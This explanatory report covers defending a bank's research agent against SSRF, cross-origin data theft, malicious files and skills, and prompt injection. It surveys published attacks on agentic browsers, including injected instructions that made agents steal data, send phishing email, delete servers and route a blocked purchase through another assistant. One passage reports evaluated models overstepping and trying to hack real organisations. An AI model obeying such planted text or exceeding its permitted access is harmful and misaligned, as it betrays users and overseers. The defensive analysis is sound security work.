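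Redirects can also defeat a careless check. Any server can answer a request by redirecting the visitor to another address, and many libraries follow redirects automatically. A public page that passes every check can therefore send the tool to the metadata service. The tool should turn off automatic following, run the full set of checks on each new address, and stop after a few redirects.

Checks in the agent's own code are not enough for a headless browser, because they cover only the first address. One page may load dozens of images, scripts and frames from different addresses, and the browser resolves those names itself. The usual solution is to send all the browser's traffic through a proxy, an intermediary server that resolves each name and runs the same checks on every request.

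### A separate network segment

An attacker who has taken over an unsandboxed browser can skip any of the checks that run on the same machine, so the bank should also put the fetch tool or browser in its own network segment, behind a firewall that lets it reach the internet but nothing internal. The firewall filters by the IP address of the actual connection, so redirects and rebinding tricks don't get around it. The agent's main program, which can read the merger folder, stays outside the segment and receives only the text of each page.

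Even a correct firewall leaves a gap on Amazon's cloud, because the standard firewall rules, called security groups, don't apply to the metadata address. The team has to turn off the machine's metadata service or give the machine no role, so that there are no credentials to steal.

The other gap concerns services on public addresses that identify customers by the address a request comes from, as many subscription databases and some company systems do. If the agent's traffic leaves through the bank's usual address, the agent can use these services without signing in. Giving the segment its own outgoing address prevents this.

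A network segment also does not stop the agent from putting private text into a request to a public site. Preventing that requires rules on the exact outgoing addresses.

### The same-origin policy

A browser can be signed in to many sites at once. Under the same-origin policy, it blocks a script on one page from reading another page's data if the two pages have different origins. An origin is the combination of an address's scheme (http or https), host name and port number. Two pages on www.example.com normally share an origin, but the same address without the "www" has a different one, as does the https version of an http page.

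Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, point out that the policy has never stopped users from copying text from one site and pasting it into another, because they have chosen to do so. An agent can also read one site, remember the text and type it into another, often using the cookies that tell each site who is signed in. But the agent may be following instructions on a hostile page. Text on that page can then cause the agent to move data between sites in ways the browser would block if a script on the page tried.

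Wang and colleagues measured how often this happens. In each run, the agent first did a task on a page with private information, such as an airline booking, and then went to a page on another origin with injected text. They counted a violation only if the agent wrote exactly the private data the injected text asked for. Their results add up to violations in 99 of 150 runs for ChatGPT Atlas with GPT-5.5 and 92 of 150 for Perplexity's Comet with Claude Sonnet 4.6. All the pages in these runs were synthetic, and the researchers wrote the attacks by hand without tuning them to the product.

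An agent can also leak data without an attacker. In one test, an open-source agentic browser opened a page that contained a frame from another origin with private data in it. The browser was asked to summarise everything and type the summary into a box on the outer page, and it copied the private data every time. It leaked nothing when it visited clean pages one after the other. The frame test is somewhat artificial, because most sites with private content refuse to load inside another site's page or withhold the user's cookies there.

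### Trail of Bits' four violations

In January 2026 the security firm Trail of Bits published *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, which classifies these failures using four zones of trust: the chat context, the AI vendor's servers, the individual sites a user visits, and the rest of the internet. Each of an agent's tools moves data between zones, and the harmful movements fall into four classes.

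| Violation | What moves | One example |
|---|---|---|
| INJECTION | Outside text into the chat context | A PDF gets the agent to claim that Yuri Gagarin walked on the moon |
| CTX_IN | Private data from a site into the chat context | The agent reads a page where the user is signed in |
| REV_CTX_IN | Data from the chat context into a site or the browser's records | The agent signs the user in to an attacker's account |
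| CTX_OUT | Data from the chat context to the internet | The agent opens an address that contains the user's name |

INJECTION, CTX_IN and CTX_OUT together make up Willison's lethal trifecta. REV_CTX_IN is outside the trifecta and can do harm even if no private data leaves. In the table's example, the agent opened a sign-in link on a page the user had asked it to summarise. The user could then have typed private information into someone else's account. Another attack filled the user's browsing history with pages the user had never visited. An operator who blocks every outward channel for stolen data may still have to deal with attacks like these.

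Trail of Bits tested "multiple" browsers but did not name them because the vendors declined coordinated disclosure. Its work therefore shows that each kind of attack is possible, but not how often it succeeds or which products it works on.

Its main long-term proposal is to extend the same-origin policy to the agent. Every page a tool loads would add its origin to a list for that chat, and every attached file would count as a separate origin. While the list is empty, the agent could send requests anywhere. With one origin listed, it could contact only that origin. With two or more, it could contact none, because nobody can tell which one influenced the model. Web search would count as several origins, so the agent could use it only while the list is empty.

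Applied strictly, this rule would end most research almost immediately. The analyst's agent begins by opening several merger documents, after which it could not even search. Without the folder, it could search once but could not then open any of the pages listed in the results. A developer could soften the rule by having a separate copy of the model, with an empty context, read each page and return only a short answer in a fixed format, but a hostile page could still falsify that answer. The rule works much better for an assistant that stays in one account, such as a mailbox, and Trail of Bits itself says the idea needs further research.

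### Tests of commercial browsers

In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven products at the University of Washington in late January and early February 2026. They built harmless test sites on two domains and asked each agent about them.

| Product | Reads frames from another origin | Reads tabs from another origin | Types into a page at the user's request |
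|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas | No | Through chat memory | Asks to switch to Agent Mode |
| ChatGPT Atlas in Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes, in Auto Browse mode |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords |

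A hostile page can steal data through products that both read across origins and type into pages. Roesner and Kohlbrenner completed such a theft only on Atlas in Agent Mode, which followed a page's instructions after the user told it to do what the page said. Claude, Comet and Gemini refused the same request, but the researchers weren't trying to write clever injections, so the refusals are weak evidence of resistance to injection. They argue that the same-origin policy in products with both abilities is only as strong as the model's resistance to injection.

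Claude for Chrome worried the researchers most because it can run its own scripts on any page. Both it and Atlas in Agent Mode also read passwords that the page displayed as dots. The researchers said Brave, Google and Microsoft sent thoughtful replies to the findings. OpenAI declined the report because the report lacked a full end-to-end prompt injection, and Anthropic and Perplexity had not answered when the paper came out.

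At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Zenity's researchers presented more than 20 issues in browsers and extensions from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity. The injected instructions came in ordinary content such as emails, calendar invitations and social media posts. SC Media reports that an invitation led Comet to take over a PC in about five seconds, which was possible because Comet could write to local files. Claude's extension sent phishing emails from the user's account and could pass some two-step sign-ins by waiting for the one-time code to arrive by email. Gemini in Chrome deleted servers that the user rented from Amazon.

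A limit on what one agent may do has to cover any other agent it can talk to, as one of the Atlas attacks shows. Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning* describes how the researchers got Atlas to put a tablet in the cart of a signed-in Amazon account. OpenAI's safeguards stopped Atlas from completing the purchase, so the researchers had Atlas ask Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, to buy the tablet. Rufus did so without any injection.

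Google patched everything that Zenity reported and paid a $1,000 bounty, according to SC Media, while the other vendors said they couldn't reproduce some flaws, had already seen them or didn't consider them worth fixing. Perplexity did fix the local file access flaw. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* reported that the Claude and Atlas attacks remained unpatched, although Zenity had told the companies about them in late 2025 and early 2026. OpenAI said it had strengthened Atlas earlier in the year and extended the same protections to browsing in the ChatGPT app. It had already decided to discontinue Atlas on 9 August.

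Zenity (2026) says some vendors treated the behaviour as intended. The company sells protection for agents, so it has an interest in calling the problem structural, though the Washington results also suggest that it is. Press reports disagree about which product did best. SC Media names Chrome, while Gulf News reports that the researchers found Atlas the best protected.

All these attacks work by manipulating the model. Lee, Keum and colleagues, in *Site Isolation is Dead*, found another route into the agent's accounts. They assumed that an attacker had taken over the renderer process for a hostile page but had not escaped the browser sandbox. That process can still exchange messages with the more privileged process that runs the agent, because the agent needs the page's text. The attacker could forge these messages to submit instructions that the agent accepted as the user's own, or to read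 stored conversations and the user's keys for model services.

The attacks worked on all nine products that Lee and colleagues tested: two open-source browsers and seven Chrome extensions. Because of the agent, attackers didn't need to escape the browser sandbox, which is normally the hard part of attacking a browser. To fix this, the agent's process should verify where each prompt came from and refuse page processes access to its stored data.

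### Chrome's agent architecture

Google has tried to build limits on an agent's authority into the browser itself. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes two main additions for Gemini in Chrome, one of which is the User Alignment Critic. This second model reviews each action the main model proposes and can veto it if it doesn't serve the user's goal. The critic receives a description of the action but no raw web content, so text on a page can't reach it directly, but it also has less information to judge by.

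The other addition is a pair of lists called Agent Origin Sets. For each task, a gating function that also receives no web content selects the relevant origins. The agent may read from origins on the read-only list, and may click and type only on those on the read-writable list. Chrome withholds everything else from the model, including frames from unrelated origins, such as advertisements. A hijacked agent could carry data only between sites involved in the task. Chrome also asks the user to confirm purchases, messages and other sensitive steps.

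Separating reading from writing suits a research agent. The analyst's agent needs to read many sites but rarely needs to type into one, so its read-writable list could be empty or contain only a search page. However, the first version tracked only the read-writable list, which leaves reading less restricted than in the full design. Roesner and Kohlbrenner also question how Chrome decides which origins are relevant, and whether hostile input could influence that decision.

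Hiding unrelated frames from the model still leaves some third-party text visible, as Iqbal (2026) reports in *What It Is, Not What It Says*. Sites let other companies' scripts write directly into their pages, and the browser treats the result as the site's own content. On 1,270 real pages, the browser misattributed 58.7% of third-party elements this way.

Iqbal's alternative, INTACT, records which script created each element, shows the model one element at a time and limits the model to actions that element allows. A heading can't trigger a click on a payment button, whatever its text. In tests on 1,091 pages with planted attacks, 12.8% got past INTACT's planning stage, compared with 73.1% for a conventional agent. Those that got past INTACT's planning stage could at most produce a request for the user's consent. The isolation disrupted 3.7% of tasks.

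### ceLLMate: rules on requests

Meng and colleagues explain that restricting what a browser agent may click fails to limit it, because a click at a given point on the screen might open an email or delete it, depending on the page. Blocking one route to a site doesn't work well either. When they barred an agent from navigating to Hacker News, it searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result.

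The ceLLMate system checks the requests that the browser sends to websites, rather than the agent's clicks, because nearly every action with an effect produces a request. For example, a request to add a login key on GitLab, a site for managing code, looks the same however the agent triggered it. Each website publishes an "agent sitemap", which translates its requests into named actions such as "view cart" or "place order". The site or another trusted party writes policies about those actions, such as allowing the agent to place an order of up to $50. A counter can limit the agent to a single order, since otherwise it could place two orders of $49.

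Before any web page can influence it, a language model reads the user's task and selects the narrowest policies that allow the task. The user confirms the selection, and a browser extension blocks every request that the policies don't allow.

Meng and colleagues tested three models on 209 shopping, travel and coding tasks. All three selected the right policies more than 94% of the time in every category. They did less well at filling in details such as a price limit, with accuracy ranging from 81% to 97% on the 32 shopping tasks that needed them.

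To test enforcement, the researchers replaced the agent with 12 scripts that attacked GitLab directly, simulating an agent completely under an attacker's control. The scripts tried to delete projects, steal access tokens and add an attacker as a collaborator. ceLLMate blocked all 12 under a policy that allowed only reading and writing problem reports. A series of page visits that took 13.93 seconds without ceLLMate took 7.25% longer with a sitemap of 100 entries and 15% longer with 300. This delay is small compared with the time an agent spends waiting for its model.

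This is a convincing test of whether ceLLMate enforces its rules, because it doesn't depend on how the attacker fooled the model. But each of the 12 attacks needed an action the policy forbade. An agent allowed to comment on problem reports could still post a secret in a comment, because ceLLMate wouldn't examine the text. It also doesn't cover WebSockets, connections that many sites use for live updates.

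For open web research, ceLLMate's bigger problem is that it needs websites to cooperate. The researchers wrote the GitLab sitemap by hand, and a research agent may open hundreds of sites that will never publish one. ceLLMate also rejects any task that doesn't name the sites involved. The analyst's question about how competition authorities have treated similar mergers names no sites, so the agent would get no access. The approach makes more sense for the bank's own systems, where one team can write both the sitemap and the policies.

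### Running the agent logged out

A simpler measure is to give the agent no accounts. Trail of Bits recommends running the agent's tools in a separate browser that shares no cookies, history or stored data with the user's. An injected instruction then can't make the agent read the user's mail or change anything in the user's name, because the agent isn't signed in as the user. However, every product in the Washington study had access to pages as the signed-in user saw them. Atlas had this access in Agent Mode only after the user switched it to a logged-in state, which then persisted.

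Trail of Bits describes, but does not measure, the drawbacks of cutting the agent off from every service the user is signed in to. This removes much of the convenience that makes these browsers attractive, and signing in again for particular tasks adds friction. The loss is greatest for an assistant that books travel or answers email. A research agent loses less, since competition authorities publish their rulings openly. The analyst would mainly lose access to subscription legal databases and paywalled newspapers.

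The bank could recover some of this. The analyst could sign in personally, download the relevant rulings and add them to the folder, which takes time but keeps the account out of the agent's reach. The bank could also buy a separate read-only account for one database and put it in a browser profile that holds no other login. A hijacked agent could then misuse only that account, a risk most banks could accept.

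Logging out doesn't protect the merger folder, though, because the agent reads those documents from the bank's own storage and can still send their contents out in a search query.

### Agents that overstep without an attacker

An agent can also exceed its authority on its own. In August, *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* (Cimpanu, 2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had disclosed such an incident. Two models the institute was evaluating took unexpected actions and tried to hack real organisations.

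Filters that look for hostile instructions don't help when an agent oversteps its limits without receiving any. According to SC Media, Bargury told the Black Hat audience that instructions telling an agent what is off limits are mostly useless, because a smart model will get around them, and that boundaries written into code are better.

A limit that the network or browser enforces applies whatever the agent's reason for trying to cross it. But the checks on private addresses protect only the bank's own network and would let through a request to someone else's public server. To keep the agent out of other people's systems, the bank has to restrict which outside sites the agent can contact and what kinds of request it can send.

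## Malware scanning of downloaded files and add-ons

Network limits control where an agent's files come from, but a permitted site, such as a competition authority's, can still serve a harmful PDF if someone has broken into it. A malware scanner examines the files themselves.

### How a scanner examines a file

The quickest method is hash lookup. The scanner computes the file's hash with a function such as SHA-256 and compares it with the hashes of known malicious files. A match is very rarely wrong, and the file doesn't have to leave the machine. But changing a single byte changes the hash, so an attacker can avoid a match by altering the file slightly for each victim.

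Pattern rules match features that survive small changes to malware, such as a stretch of code or the address of a server that a malware family connects to. Analysts often write these rules in YARA, a language made for the purpose. Attackers try to evade the rules by compressing or encrypting the parts of the file that would match.

In structural analysis, the scanner takes the file apart according to its format. It checks whether a PDF contains a script, whether a Word document contains macros (small programs stored in the document), and whether the file is really the type its name suggests. This can catch new attacks, but many legitimate spreadsheets also contain macros, so the result is often only a suspicion.

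The scanner can also run the file on an isolated machine and record which programs it starts, which files it changes and which addresses it contacts. Encrypted malware has to decrypt itself to run, so hiding the code is less effective against this test. However, the test can take minutes, and some malware does nothing if it detects a test machine. Vendors also call this machine a sandbox, but it is separate from the browser sandbox.

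Most services combine several methods. Google's VirusTotal checks each submitted file with about 70 antivirus engines, according to Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *ClawHub Security Signals*. VirusTotal's *Process trees in Livehunt* (2026) describes YARA rules that search the record of a test run, so a rule can match one program starting another. VirusTotal also uses a language model, Code Insight, to describe what a file does. VirusTotal's *Crowdsourced AI += Knostic* (2026) announced AI verdicts from a second company on add-ons for the VS Code programming editor.

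Malware scanners check the file itself, whereas address reputation lists rate the site it comes from. A list can stop a download before it starts, but it has no record of a new domain and still gives a respectable site a good rating just after someone has hacked it.

Content disarm copies a file's text, images and layout into a new document and leaves out macros, scripts and embedded files, without trying to decide whether the file is malicious. This works against attacks that no scanner would recognise, but it breaks interactive forms and digital signatures. An agent that only needs the text loses almost nothing. Hostile instructions written in the text remain in the new document, and detecting them requires a different kind of tool.

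### When a download becomes dangerous

A downloaded file does nothing until a program or a person opens it. The risk depends on whether the agent's software parses the file (reads its format to extract the contents), whether something executes it, and whether the agent gives it to the user.

| Download | What may be harmful | When it does harm |
|---|---|---|
| PDF | Malformed data that exploits a flaw in the parser, or scripts | When the agent parses it, or when the user opens it |
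| Office file | The same, plus macros | When the agent parses it, or when the user opens it and allows macros |
| Archive, such as a ZIP file | Contents that expand to an enormous size or overwrite other files | When a program unpacks it, and again when something opens the contents |
| Dataset | Spreadsheet formulas, or a script that comes with the data | When the agent runs the script, or when the user opens the spreadsheet |
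| Model file | Program code, in formats such as Python's pickle | When a program loads it, which also executes the code |
| Skill (an add-on for an agent) | Scripts and written instructions | When the agent runs the scripts or follows the instructions |

Using a different file format removes some of these risks. Safetensors files store a model's numbers without any code, so a team that accepts only safetensors doesn't have to scan for hostile pickle files.

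The analyst's agent can't run code, so its main risks come from parsing files and passing them to the analyst. Developers easily overlook the risk of passing files on. A macro that does nothing on the agent's Linux server may run on the analyst's Windows laptop, and the analyst is more likely to trust a spreadsheet that came from the bank's own research tool. Instead of the original file, the agent could attach a copy with macros and other active content removed.

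### A flaw in a PDF parser

Apache Tika is an open-source library that extracts text from many types of document, and developers often use it to prepare files for language models. In 2025 its maintainers disclosed a flaw in how it handled XFA, a format for forms inside PDFs. Just extracting text from a PDF with a crafted form could make Tika follow references to outside resources, which an attacker could use to read files on the server or make the server send requests to internal addresses.

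Tika's maintainers published their first advisory in August, naming the PDF module. They published a second (CVE-2025-66516) in December because the faulty code was in Tika's core. Anyone who had updated only the PDF module was still vulnerable and needed version 3.2.2 or later of the core.

If the bank's fetch tool used an old copy of Tika, a hostile PDF could access the merger folder without any action by the model. Hash lookup would miss a newly made PDF. Structural analysis could flag every PDF with an XFA form, but this would also block some genuine government forms. Updating Tika fixes this flaw, and isolating the parser limits the damage from future ones. The scanner and the disarm tool also need isolating, because both have to parse the hostile file.

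### Malicious skills on ClawHub

Skills are an especially risky download because an agent is supposed to follow their instructions. A skill is a folder with a file of instructions and sometimes scripts. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and can execute commands there. Many of its skills come from a public marketplace called ClawHub.

At the start of 2026, anyone whose GitHub account was at least a week old could publish skills on ClawHub. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find 341 Malicious ClawHub Skills Stealing Data from OpenClaw Users* (2026) reported that the firm Koi Security audited 2,857 skills and found 341 malicious ones. Of these, 335 used a fake installation requirement to deliver a program that steals passwords and other data from Macs.

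VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2 February 2026) reported that hundreds of the more than 3,016 skills Code Insight had analysed showed malicious characteristics. Some were only badly written, but VirusTotal classed 314 skills from one publisher as malicious. No antivirus engine flagged the example VirusTotal examined, a skill called "Yahoo Finance". Its archive contained almost no code, just instructions to download a program from elsewhere and run it. Code Insight detected the skill because it analyses the instructions as well as the code.

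A skill can also bring in software that isn't in its folder. As *skills registry threat models* (2026) points out, installing one skill can trigger installations through several package managers, the tools programmers use to download other people's code. A scan of the skill alone would miss anything harmful in those packages.

Deleting a bad skill may not undo its effects. VirusTotal described one whose installer added text to the files that OpenClaw loads every time it runs, so the text could keep influencing the agent after the skill was deleted. VirusTotal recommends locking these files by default and reviewing every change to them.

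### The scanning that ClawHub added

OpenClaw responded in February by having VirusTotal scan every skill published on ClawHub. According to OpenClaw, ClawHub packs each skill into a ZIP file in a fixed way, so that identical contents always give the same hash, and looks up that hash in VirusTotal. If VirusTotal has no Code Insight verdict for the file, ClawHub uploads the whole package for analysis. ClawHub automatically approves skills with a benign verdict, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It also rescans every active skill daily.

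OpenClaw's maintainers called the scanning "not a silver bullet" and told users that a clean result doesn't mean a skill is safe. They explained that virus signatures won't match a skill that uses ordinary language to make an agent do something harmful.

Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May. Two delivered data-stealing programs for Macs, and one had passed ClawHub's automated audit even though it used the same kind of fake requirement as the early wave. A third was a file too large for many scanners to process, and VirusTotal had passed it as clean. A scanner that skips a file should report it as unscanned, and the agent should not treat the file as clean.

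The other two were financial schemes. One gave advice on banks and brokers, but took its recommendations from a list on the publisher's server, with links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could edit the list at any time without changing the skill's files, so ClawHub's daily scan would not have detected the edit. OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts. On 1 June it also announced that NVIDIA would help screen skills.

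Two days later, Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026) reported that the firm had got malicious skills past every scanner it tested: ClawHub's detector, Cisco's open-source skill scanner, and the three scanners used by skills.sh, Vercel's skill directory. The firm made four malicious skills, three of them in less than an hour. The fourth took a few hours because the researchers had to keep rewording it.

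The Trail of Bits test shows that a determined attacker can get past the scanners with little effort. The attacker can run the same scanner privately and keep changing a skill until it passes, while the scanner stays the same. Because Trail of Bits set out to beat the scanners, its test doesn't show what share of ordinary malware they catch.

Stricter rules would also block legitimate skills. Trail of Bits found that Anthropic's official skills for office documents contain a script that loads outside code into another program, which would look alarming in a skill from an unknown author. The script probably works around a restriction in Anthropic's hosted environment. Trail of Bits therefore recommends that organisations choose trusted skills themselves, fix the exact versions and control who may update them. This is easy to do for a research agent that needs only a few skills.

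### How often the scanners are right

Koc and colleagues, who work at the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, compared three scanners on 67,453 ClawHub skills. VirusTotal looks mainly for known malware, a static scanner searches for risky patterns in code and text, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector assesses a skill's instructions and the capabilities it requests. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 skills, but only 468 were flagged by all three.

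The scanners flag different skills partly because they check for different things. ClawHub's final review, done by a language model, classed 206 skills as malicious. VirusTotal had flagged 73% of these and SkillSpector 7%. Of the skills classed as suspicious, SkillSpector flagged 75% and VirusTotal 13%. Koc and colleagues warn that the review's verdicts are not ground truth, so these figures don't measure the scanners' accuracy.

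*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) used human judgement instead. Two annotators with software security experience labelled 180 ClawHub skills without seeing the scanners' results, then settled their disagreements. They decided that 69 deserved a human review. The researchers weighted the results to represent the 276 skills they had sampled from.

| Scanner | Flagged, of the skills that needed review | Passed, of the skills that didn't | Correct, of the skills it flagged |
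|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61% | 81% | 67% |
| Static analysis | 22% | 95% | 75% |
| VirusTotal | 25% | 85% | 51% |

Even among skills that no scanner had flagged, about 24% needed review. "Needed review" is much broader than "malicious", since it includes skills that are careless with privacy or money. This makes the table a somewhat unfair test of VirusTotal, whose engines look mostly for malware. The sample of 276 included only skills whose files exactly matched a March archive, so the rates may not hold for ClawHub as a whole.

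### Why most alerts can be false

Even a much better scanner would raise mostly false alarms if malicious files were rare. Suppose an agent downloads 10,000 files, of which 10 are malicious, and the scanner detects 95% of malicious files and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. It would flag about 10 malicious files and 50 harmless ones.

If 10 of 10,000 downloaded files are malicious, a scanner that detects 95% of malicious files and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones will catch 9.5 of the 10 on average. It will also flag about 50 harmless files, so only about 16% of its roughly 60 alerts will be real. A better detection rate would help little, since catching all 10 malicious files would raise that share only to about 17%.

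The share of alerts that are real depends heavily on how common malicious files are. In Koi's audit, about 12% of the skills were malicious. If the same hypothetical scanner checked skills from that marketplace, about 96% of its alerts would be real. An alert about a stranger's skill therefore deserves more weight than an alert about a PDF from a court's website, even when both come from the same scanner.

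Real scanners may be far worse than the invented one. At the language-model scanner's rates from the table, the 10,000 downloads would produce about 1,880 alerts, only six of them correct. The comparison is rough because those rates measure something broader than malware detection.

How much false alarms matter depends on what happens after an alert. If an analyst has to investigate all 60, they may soon start dismissing them without looking. A research agent can often skip the flagged file and find another source. Losing 50 harmless files out of 10,000 is acceptable as long as the agent lists in its report any important document it skipped, so that the analyst can get it another way.

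### VirusTotal inside the agent

Agents can also check files with VirusTotal as they work. In April, VirusTotal (2026) described two plugins for this, both community projects rather than official releases. The plugin for the Hermes agent hashes each file the agent writes and adds VirusTotal's verdict to the model's context.

The Hermes plugin uploads some files automatically, mainly compiled programs, so that VirusTotal's community can analyse new malware. It never automatically uploads scripts, source code or plain text, and it has a built-in list of blocked files, such as those holding passwords or encryption keys. It uploads archives only if the user has turned that on.

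By default, the plugin is only advisory and fails open, so the agent continues if the plugin can't reach VirusTotal. An optional setting blocks a file, but only if VirusTotal has already flagged its exact hash. This should cause very few false alarms, but it won't stop a new malicious file.

The other plugin, VT-sentinel, watches the folders where OpenClaw saves files. It can quarantine known malware and asks for consent before uploading PDFs or office documents. Its ClawHub marketplace listing, *VT Sentinel*, advises users to choose a privacy setting before installing the plugin because it may upload file contents.

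VirusTotal now has an official connection for agents too. The free connection allows 1,000 lookups a day and can check web addresses as well as files. VirusTotal lists the Hermes plugin alongside it, but not VT-sentinel.

### The privacy cost of a shared scanner

VirusTotal shares submitted files with its community and partners and warns that submissions are "not confidential". If the bank's agent uploaded the draft offer to check it for malware, it would disclose the merger to strangers. Uploading a web address can also expose a private document, because some addresses contain a code that lets anyone with the link open it.

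Looking up a file's hash reveals much less than uploading the file. VirusTotal can't reconstruct a document from its hash, although it can recognise a file it already has. A series of lookups for rulings about one industry might hint at what the bank is working on, but the bank's search queries probably reveal more.

Hash lookup is least useful for the files that most need checking. An unknown hash could belong to new malware or to a confidential document that only the bank and its lawyers have. VirusTotal tells agents not to treat an unfamiliar file as permission to upload it, and to ask before submitting a user's own documents. But its upload tools don't require confirmation each time, so unless the agent's own software does, the user's protection depends on the model following that advice. An attacker could inject an instruction to "scan" the valuation, and uploading it would publish it.

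The bank can avoid this by allowing only hash lookups through the shared service and scanning unknown files on its own servers. A local scanner may miss more malware than VirusTotal's 70 engines, but that seems a reasonable trade for confidential documents. For PDFs from public websites, the bank could allow uploads from a separate program that can't read the merger folder.

### Rehberger's attack on Claude Code

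In August 2026 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that an attack may need little that a scanner would recognise. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that he asked Anthropic's coding agent to summarise a web page and the attacker's code ended up running on the machine. He used Opus 5 in auto mode, a combination that had withstood all of Trajectory Labs' injection attacks.

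The page led Claude to download an archive of encoded records. Claude refused to run the included decoding program and wrote its own, but when Claude ran its version, Python loaded a hostile file from the archive. Rehberger had made and disguised that file for the attack, so its hash would not have been on any list of known malware. A scanner might still have caught it by its patterns or structure. Testing the included decoder would probably have missed the attack, because the harm came from running the program Claude wrote later.

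Rehberger tried three versions of the attack five times each, and each version succeeded three or four times. With so few runs the true rate could be quite different, but the attack is clearly repeatable. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, accepted a reader's point that this wasn't a classic prompt injection, since Claude never followed a malicious instruction from the page. He added that in a few runs Claude noticed the malware and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command.

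Anthropic told Rehberger that the behaviour was as designed. In his paraphrase, the company called auto mode "a convenience feature backed by a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee". Rehberger advises running coding agents in an isolated environment, restricting their network access and keeping passwords and keys out of their reach. The analyst's agent can't run code, so the same archive could not have attacked it this way.

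## Hostile instructions and planted claims in page text

A web page can harm the analyst's agent with ordinary sentences, without malware or a parser flaw. Some hostile pages contain instructions, such as the page with text directing AI systems to look up the valuation. Others contain only false or slanted claims, which the agent may repeat in its report.

Models resist orders far better than they did a year ago, but planted claims remain hard to stop.

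### Injection detectors and trained resistance

An injection detector is a classifier that checks a page before the agent's model reads it and estimates how likely the page is to contain text meant to command an AI. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the agent's program drops the page or warns the model. A low threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless pages, such as an article that quotes an injection to explain it. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* describes classifiers that check all untrusted content entering the model's context for commands in hidden text, manipulated images and deceptive buttons.

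Another defence is to train the agent's model to resist planted instructions. Anthropic puts such instructions in simulated web pages during training and rewards the model for recognising them and refusing to comply, even when the text sounds official or urgent. SecAlign trains a model to prefer answering the user's request over obeying an instruction planted in the data. Spotlighting, a simpler method, marks where outside text begins and ends and leaves the model unchanged.

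Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5, which it released in November 2025, against an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each test environment. The attacker succeeded in 8.0% of attempts against the model alone, and in 1.4% once Anthropic added its improved safeguards. Anthropic considered even a 1% rate a meaningful risk. It also found that human experts consistently think of more creative attacks than automated systems do, so a skilled person might have succeeded more often.

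### Attack success rates in 2026

AI companies publish injection results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, but they don't all count successes the same way. A per-attempt rate is the share of all attacks that worked. A per-scenario rate is the share of test situations in which at least one attack worked, so it rises as the attacker gets more tries.

The figures below come from the companies' own system cards. VentureBeat reported the browser results for Claude Opus 4.8, and The Decoder reported those for Opus 5 and the benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. OpenAI's results appear in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

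| Model | Test | How successes count | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser, 129 environments | Per attempt | 31.5% without safeguards, 0.5% with them |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | Across all scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark | After 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | After 15 attempts | 2.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | After 15 attempts | 2.6% |
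| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | After 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | OpenAI's indirect injection tests | Average over attacks | 3.77%, 3.32% and 2.94% |

Opus 5's browser result is very good, though zero successes in 129 scenarios is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.3% (at 95% confidence). The Gray Swan result of 2.0% within 15 attempts shows that the model isn't immune. If those attempts were independent, the rate would be about 0.13% per attempt, far below OpenAI's averages. But OpenAI used different attacks, so this doesn't show that Opus 5 is safer than GPT-5.6.

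Anthropic probably made the attacks harder between its tests of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.8. Without safeguards, the rate was 8.0% for Opus 4.5 and 31.5% for Opus 4.8, but VentureBeat found that rates on the newer test fell with each generation, from 50.7% for Sonnet 4.6. Most of Opus 4.8's protection came from the safeguards around the model. If the bank builds its own agent on a company's model, it should check which of those safeguards it gets.

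In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, instructions hidden in emails, web pages and files succeeded far more often than direct attacks, in which the user tries to override higher-priority instructions. According to TechRepublic, the model failed on only about 0.05% of direct attacks, which OpenAI generated with GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack other models. TechRepublic notes that OpenAI's percentages describe attempts in its test environments, not the chance of a breach in real use.

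Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model on an external benchmark of indirect injection. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test. But Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests least often of the models evaluated, so resistance to injection doesn't imply caution in general.

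Repeated attempts can raise these rates sharply. VentureBeat reports that in a test of Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface, one attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, while 200 attempts produced at least one success 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with safeguards on. If the attempts were independent, at least one of the 200 would almost certainly succeed, so some scenarios probably resist nearly every attempt while others fail quickly. As with the skill scanners, an attacker can look for the weak scenarios in private, so the bank's agent might see only the page that worked.

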